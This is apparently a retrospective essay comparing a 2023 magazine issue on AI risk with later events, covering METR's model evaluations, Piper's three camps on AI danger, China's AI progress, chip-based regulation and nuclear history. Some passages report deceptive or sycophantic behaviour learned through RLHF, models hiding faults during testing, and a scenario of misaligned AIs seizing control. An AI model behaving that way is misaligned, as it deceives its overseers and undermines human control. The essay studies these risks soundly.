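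In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company's November 2026 rules, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, require a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These rules are close to what Barnes asked for, but OpenAI wrote them for itself. Barnes had also wished for a strictly enforced regime that everyone had to accept, though she admitted this was wishful.

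Barnes's team, now called METR, has moved away from testing one model just before its release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that periodic assessments of a whole company were much more promising for finding misalignment. This follows from Barnes's point about internal use, since an evaluation at release comes too late to catch what a model has done inside the company.

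In October 2026 Barnes and two colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. They worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it removed nothing. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models' misalignment was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. It found the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." Barnes had similarly judged in 2023 that alignment wasn't yet good enough to be a significant factor in keeping models safe.

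This reassurance may not last, because it depends on the models' limits. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined another part of the same document, on AI that automates AI research. It again rates the catastrophic risk as low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Later that month Barnes and ten colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

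Evaluators now see much more than Barnes's team did in 2023, but they can't always publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative to protect information that could help its competitors. OpenAI has also brought in METR and three other groups, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasting model Alexander discussed, now works on such investigations at METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that outside scientists need to see the evidence because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. For example, it is hard to tell whether a company's training has made its models safer or just taught them to do well on safety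 benchmarks.

### Piper's three views of the danger

Barnes's approach assumes that models become dangerous gradually enough for tests to give a warning. Some safety researchers reject this, as Kelsey Piper explains in *A Field Guide to AI Safety*. In May 2023 the heads of several leading labs signed a statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, and Piper asks why they were building it anyway. Her answer is that researchers disagree profoundly about what the danger is. She estimated that between 100 and 1,000 people worked on making very powerful AI do what its creators want. Some of them thought death was nearly certain, while some of their colleagues put the chance of catastrophe at about 5%.

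Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects an "intelligence explosion." The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term in 1965 for what would happen once a machine could design better machines. Yudkowsky thinks intelligence has a critical point, somewhere between chimpanzees and humans, and that an AI which passed it would improve itself and surpass people almost overnight. Researchers would get only one attempt. They wouldn't notice the important failures until the system was superhuman, and a nearly aligned system would be little help, because its much more powerful successor would be nowhere near aligned. Piper writes that little of the research based on these premises looks promising even to the people who do it, and that if the premises are right, developers should stop until someone has a better idea. She accepts a weak version of Yudkowsky's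 claim, since AI already helped programmers build more AI, but finds the strong version much less certain. Many of Yudkowsky's critics think he might be right and object mainly to his confidence, which he has put at 99%.

Piper associates a more gradual danger with Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and others at Open Philanthropy, and with Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center and had helped to develop RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings. This method can go wrong because people sometimes rate wrong answers highly. In Cotra's example, the Catholic Church of about 1500 trains an AI and marks it down whenever it correctly reports that the Earth goes round the Sun. An AI that is good at telling people what they want to hear would outscore an honest one, and it would still be useful enough to sell. Companies would therefore use such systems throughout the economy. Eventually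 the AIs could outnumber people and think faster, and they could take control without being any smarter than humans. They might use force, buy up nearly all land and capital, or help one country to crush its rivals in exchange for power.

People who hold this view favour research, such as Barnes's tests, that detects misalignment, measures what current models can do, or finds out what a model is "really thinking." They expect AI to improve continuously, so they hope that methods developed on today's models will carry over to later ones, and that moderately capable AI will help improve the methods. They also care about how much control people keep over things like chip supply chains. Piper warns that the existing proposals may not be enough for extremely powerful systems. She adds that nearly all such incremental work would be useless if the explosion happened overnight.

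The optimists in Piper's account expect companies to solve alignment on the way to building useful products. On this view, an AI that makes things up or misbehaves under unusual inputs won't be worth much, so developers will have to fix those faults anyway. This favours ordinary engineering over pauses and regulation. Her closest example is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who claimed that a system could be guaranteed steerable if it optimised its objectives while running. Piper calls the claim of a guarantee "false and, frankly, unserious," though she allows that LeCun's real views are probably subtler than his tweets. She gives more weight to the many lab researchers who expected existing methods to be good enough, but objects that engineers kept having to plug new loopholes. A pleasing product also isn't much evidence that alignment is solved if RLHF teaches models to please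 people.

### Does the division still hold?

Piper's groups are useful for a newcomer, but they combine two separate questions: how suddenly AI will improve and how hard it will be to align. Someone can expect slow progress and still think failure is likely, as Max Harms roughly did in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. The optimists are an especially loose group. LeCun was proposing a different way to build AI, while the lab researchers trusted their existing approach. Piper is also gentlest with the view held by staff of the magazine's funder, and she has no category for researchers who worry more about human misuse than about AI taking over.

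*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found that many saw a takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but more of them opposed the standard views than the interviewer had expected. So even specialists disagreed about more than whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right.

By late 2026 some of the people Piper placed in the gradual camp, including Tom Davidson, were taking an intelligence explosion more seriously. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), his response to METR's November assessment, describes a loop in which better AI supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces better AI. For the loop to speed up by itself, each step has to be strong enough even when compute stays fixed. Davidson thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of compute getting in the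 way, which rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. A shortage could still come later, so he considers an explosion more likely than before but "far from inevitable." Cotra also sees vast uncertainty about whether self-improvement will suddenly produce AI that could overpower humanity.

Neither of them shares Yudkowsky's near-certainty of disaster, but they now differ less from him on what to do. According to Piper's essay, Yudkowsky's premises imply that people should stop building powerful AI. Cotra reports that some researchers and industry leaders now want to slow AI development soon because they think the risk of losing control has become urgent.

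The optimists' prediction has done worse. They expected that AI wouldn't be very useful until developers were good at aligning it, but companies have sold very useful models without being able to show that they are aligned. A milder version of the optimists' view, that companies will act when faults are visible, could still be right. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to improve safety after a series of misalignment incidents. That kind of response doesn't help with faults that a model hides during testing.

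## What did it say about China, chips and regulation?

Barnes's tests work only if developers agree to take them or their governments require it. Other pieces in the issue discuss who else might build powerful AI and whether governments could do anything about it. In 2023, people in Washington usually named China as the other country that might build it, but Jeffrey Ding thought Americans had exaggerated what China could do.

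### How far behind was China?

Ding traced the exaggeration to July 2017, when a national plan made AI a strategic priority and many Western observers assumed that China was already a leader. They made the same mistake with each new Chinese model. Wu Dao 2.0 attracted attention, but its makers released no paper and gave the public no access, and people soon stopped talking about it. Baidu's Ernie Bot, the main Chinese rival to ChatGPT, did worse on many language benchmarks.

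His measurement came from a report he had written with Jenny Xiao for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They found that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match GPT-3 on various benchmarks.

Ding gave two reasons for the lag. OpenAI and DeepMind were free to try things that might not make money, while the best Chinese labs, at companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, had to meet commercial targets. The Chinese labs put serious resources into a large model only after someone else had shown that it worked. They also seemed to lack a technique for improving models with human ratings, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3 in InstructGPT. Ding saw nothing like it among the 26 Chinese language models in the review.

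The evidence that Chinese labs lacked RLHF was weak. The review covered only 2020 to 2022, and a lab could have used the technique without publishing a paper on it. Ding acknowledged that he might have missed something. He thought the principle looked easy to copy but suspected that making it work took engineering know-how that papers leave out.

The lag has since shrunk. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months and never by more than 14. At the end of that period, the best Chinese models scored about 145, a level OpenAI's o3 had passed in April. But every model at the frontier was American, so Ding was right that Chinese labs were following.

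Figures for 2026 suggest a smaller gap. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the top US and Chinese models 2.7% apart. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) reported that Kimi K3 ranked third on one outside index and beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published.

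"Near parity" is generous, since a small difference in scores can take months to make up. The best models with downloadable weights, now mostly Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Ding's explanation for the lag has held up less well than his description of it. DeepSeek belongs to a hedge fund and Moonshot is a start-up, so neither fits his account of a large company's lab pursuing commercial targets. Chinese labs have also since acquired the missing technique. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained to reason using reinforcement learning, and published the method.

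### Censorship and the final rules

In April 2023 the Chinese government published draft rules on generative AI that would require training data to be accurate and objective, and to respect privacy and intellectual property. Asked whether this could cripple Chinese labs, Ding predicted that the government would soften these requirements. He didn't expect it to loosen its control over services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capacities," whose providers have to keep politically sensitive material off them. Training can't reliably stop a chatbot from discussing Tiananmen Square, so a company would also need to filter its answers. Ding thought this burden might push developers towards business products that ordinary consumers would hardly notice.

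He was right about the rules. The final version, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, took effect in August 2023. It requires developers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy of their data, where the draft had required them to guarantee it. The rules exempt AI that a company doesn't offer to the public in China and keep the security assessments for services that could sway public opinion.

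Chinese companies released chatbots to consumers despite censorship. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public about two weeks after the rules took effect, and DeepSeek and Moonshot offer chatbots to anyone.

### Inventing AI and using it

Ding's other main claim was about diffusion capacity, a country's ability to spread a technology throughout its economy rather than invent it. The United States invented relatively little in the late 19th century but was very good at putting European advances, such as those in chemical engineering, to work in industry. The Soviet Union had many great scientists after the Second World War but struggled to get their advances into its economy. Ding thought Americans paid too much attention to China's patents, publications and research budgets, on which it scored extremely well. China was middling on measures such as businesses' use of information technology and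 the links between universities and industry.

Ding expected AI to spread slowly through China because, like cloud computing, industrial software and industrial robots, it needs skilled workers and experience with earlier technology. Mobile payments and high-speed rail spread there very quickly, but Ding said that few people had credit cards for mobile payments to displace, and that consumers need no special skills to pay by phone.

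As evidence on skills, he said that about 100 Chinese universities had at least one researcher who had published at a top AI conference, compared with about 400 American ones. He was trying to estimate how many places could train an ordinary engineer to fine-tune an existing model. This measure is indirect, because a university can teach fine-tuning without publishing research, and a conference paper is closer to the kind of achievement he said other people overcounted.

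Ding kept to this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which argues that countries gain power by spreading general-purpose technologies across many industries, and that the United States is better placed than China to do this with AI. China's best models could therefore catch up with America's without disproving his argument.

In 2023 Ding said that open-source techniques, which help technology spread faster, weren't available to Chinese companies. That was already hard to reconcile with his remark that most Chinese researchers used PyTorch and TensorFlow, two American open-source tools. Chinese labs now lead in downloadable models, and some American companies use them. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he found good, fast and cheap.

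American companies' use of Chinese models contradicts the view that China couldn't make good ones, but it fits Ding's theory rather well, because American companies also put foreign inventions to work in the 19th century. A better reason to doubt Ding is that he said China would struggle in industrial robotics, and Caixin Global lists robots among the areas where China leads. That list doesn't show how widely Chinese firms use AI in their ordinary work, which is what the theory is about.

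### Safety and privacy in China

About half of the roughly 20 Chinese models Ding checked came with a section on ethics, governance or safety. Most of these sections dealt with bias, fairness and toxic content, concerns that he thought had largely come from Western organisations. Some Chinese researchers also worried about more powerful systems. Zhou Zhihua, who leads a top research group at Nanjing University, had written that researchers shouldn't even touch "strong AI." But Ding found such discussions less developed than in the West.

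Concern about privacy came from the Chinese public. An investigative report on delivery drivers, who worked to deadlines set by an algorithm, had turned many people against intrusive software. People often cared about practical harms such as theft from a bank account, but some academics also wanted protection from the state. Lao Dongyan, a professor at Tsinghua University, criticised facial recognition in the Beijing metro. Many people also objected when officials kept using health codes while COVID controls were ending.

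In a final exchange that is in Asterisk's print edition but not on its website, the interviewer asked whether people in China were discussing safety evaluations of models. Ding hadn't seen any such discussion, but he could imagine Chinese organisations submitting models to a recognised public test, because the facial-recognition company Megvii had taken part in an MIT project on racial bias. Such testing has since begun in China. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for dangers including self-replication and deception.

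### Balwit's case for regulating chips

Avital Balwit, who already worked at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in Asterisk for compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres needed to build it. Chips are physical objects, so they are harder to copy and hide than code or data, and each can do only a known number of operations per second. Fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced AI chips, and manufacturers already marked each chip with a hard-to-remove number. A chip cost $10,000 to $40,000, and training a leading model took a data centre the size of a football field, so only governments and large companies could afford to train one.

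Balwit wanted a registry of who owned each advanced chip. Anyone with many of them would have to register a training run in advance, describing the model, its safety measures and the evaluations planned for it. To let regulators check this, the chips would occasionally save snapshots of their work, and an algorithm would hide the trade secrets in them. Yonadav Shavit, a doctoral researcher at Harvard, had suggested the method, but parts of it had yet to be invented. Governments could begin at once with simpler rules requiring data centres to report very large runs and to check their customers' identities, as banks do. They could fine violators, confiscate their chips or stop a run midway.

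Export controls would keep the chips in countries that enforced the rules. Balwit thought the United States could set this up almost alone, because American companies designed nearly all the relevant chips. The country would need help from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, and the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses, and she expected both to cooperate. The plan would spare small academic projects and start-ups. She left the question of what counts as safe to evaluations such as Barnes's.

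Balwit also considered how a developer might get round the rules. Training GPT-3 on laptops would take about 10,000 MacBook Pros a month and cost $24 million for the machines, when the same job on proper chips cost less than $1 million. She thought Chinese labs, which export controls had cut off from the best chips, might still try to link older chips or distant clusters. In practice they found ways to train good models with less compute. These are some of Epoch AI's estimates, of which those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative:

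| Model | Country | Released | Operations in training | Capabilities score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | US | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 4 | US | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | US | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

Kimi K2 Thinking scored far above GPT-4 with a fifth of GPT-4's compute, and almost as high as Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of Grok 4's.

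### The trouble with compute thresholds

Governments have since put compute thresholds into law, though more crudely than Balwit proposed. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Both laws use compute as a sign of how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be. The estimates in the table suggest that compute is unreliable for this. GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, and DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4 with about a fifth.

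A model below California's threshold isn't a frontier model under the law, however capable it is. Its developer therefore doesn't have to make the disclosures required for a frontier model's release, but still has general duties if it has trained another model above the threshold. Of the five models in the table, only Grok 4 is above California's threshold. The European threshold is ten times lower, so GPT-4 and GPT-5 are also above it, but the two Chinese models are not.

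Lowering the compute threshold would help only for a while. If algorithms triple in efficiency each year, as Alexander's later figures suggest, a developer can match an old model with a tenth of the compute after about two years. If regulators kept lowering the threshold to match, it would eventually cover the small projects that Balwit wanted to spare.

Better algorithms would weaken her registry less than the thresholds. A company with many chips can gain more from them than a company with few, so regulators could still use a list of the largest chip owners to decide which companies to watch. But the registry would miss people who download a finished model and fine-tune it on a few chips, and that gap became much larger once downloadable models were only months behind the best.

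### What if chips stop improving?

Cotra's forecasting model assumed that compute would keep getting cheaper. In "The Transistor Cliff," Sarah Constantin asks what would happen if it didn't. She begins with OpenAI's 2020 finding that ten times as much compute reduces a language model's prediction error by about 11%. Developers who rely on this effect need ever more compute, and for decades better chips had supplied much of it. Moore's law originally described growth in the number of transistors on a chip at the lowest price per transistor. By that standard it stalled in 2011, when transistors stopped getting cheaper.

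Chips were still getting faster, but Constantin expected two physical limits to stop transistors from shrinking by about 2030. A transistor is a switch, and a smaller one takes less energy to flip. At a length of about four or five nanometres, the random motion of heat would be enough to turn a silicon transistor on and off. The other limit comes from manufacturing. Factories print circuit patterns with ultraviolet light, which can't produce details much smaller than half its wavelength. X-rays have shorter wavelengths, but they scatter electrons and blur the pattern.

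She thought memory might be a tighter constraint. Processors spend much of a training run waiting for data from separate memory chips. Over 20 years, processors had become 90,000 times faster, but memory could supply data only 30 times faster. If that continued, and developers refused to let the waiting time more than double, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040. In that case, she wrote, GPT-5 might arrive in 2040.

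GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but its name alone is weak evidence because the model probably took only about three times as much compute as GPT-4. Grok 4 is a better test because Epoch AI estimates that it took about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is already more than Constantin's limit for 2040.

Her calculation was wrong because a company that buys more chips also gets the memory attached to each one. She acknowledged in a footnote that the limit assumes developers don't increase the amount of data a model processes between updates. She also listed possible ways around the limit, including stacked memory and algorithms that use memory less often, and thought they might allow compute to grow 100- to 1,000-fold by 2030.

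Transistors may still reach their limits when expected, but chips could keep improving. Constantin suggested stacking transistors in layers, designing chips specially for AI, or computing with light. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* that standard chips could still become 50 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient.

Constantin's conclusion has held up better than her arithmetic. She expected that if developers could no longer improve models by making them bigger, progress would come from better algorithms and specialised training. She thought it would then be harder to predict, and might slow to an "AI winter" or speed up. Compute kept growing, but much of the progress came from new methods anyway. In September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Since then,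 the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with six for models without this ability.

### Two histories of the bomb

Like Balwit, General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, put faith in a scarce material. By the end of the Second World War he had secretly secured 97% of the world's known uranium. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts that Groves told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviet Union would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb in complete secrecy. Physicists who knew fewer secrets tended to say five or six. The Soviets tested one in August 1949. The uranium shortage slowed them down, but uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful, and Groves hadn't accounted for Stalin's willingness to force an impoverished country to pay for the project.

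Gordin's lesson for AI is about forecasting. People rarely specified whether "having a bomb" meant a reactor, a test or an arsenal, and many kept predicting "five years" as the years went by. Forecasters of human-level AI face corporate rather than military secrecy, and their target is even vaguer. His history doesn't show whether human-level AI will come sooner or later than they expect.

Carl Robichaud's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* asks why the bomb spread so little. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The article attributes this mainly to governments that could have built the bomb and chose not to. Allies offered them protection. Export controls and sanctions made the weapons harder to pursue, and a norm against acquiring them took hold.

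Robichaud draws three lessons for AI. Weak early rules can become stronger, as the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty did after India's nuclear test in 1974 and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. Regulators should find the choke point, which for AI is probably compute. Norms of restraint also matter.

He qualifies the comparison. Nuclear inspectors know what a safe reactor looks like and which activities could lead to a bomb, but nobody had agreed which AI activities were unsafe. Civilian AI might also be as dangerous as military AI. The taboo on nuclear weapons arose only after people had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Most countries gave up little of commercial value when they renounced the bomb, whereas an AI company that held back would give up its main product. And inspectors can seal a store of enriched uranium, but no one can recall a model that thousands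 of people have already downloaded.
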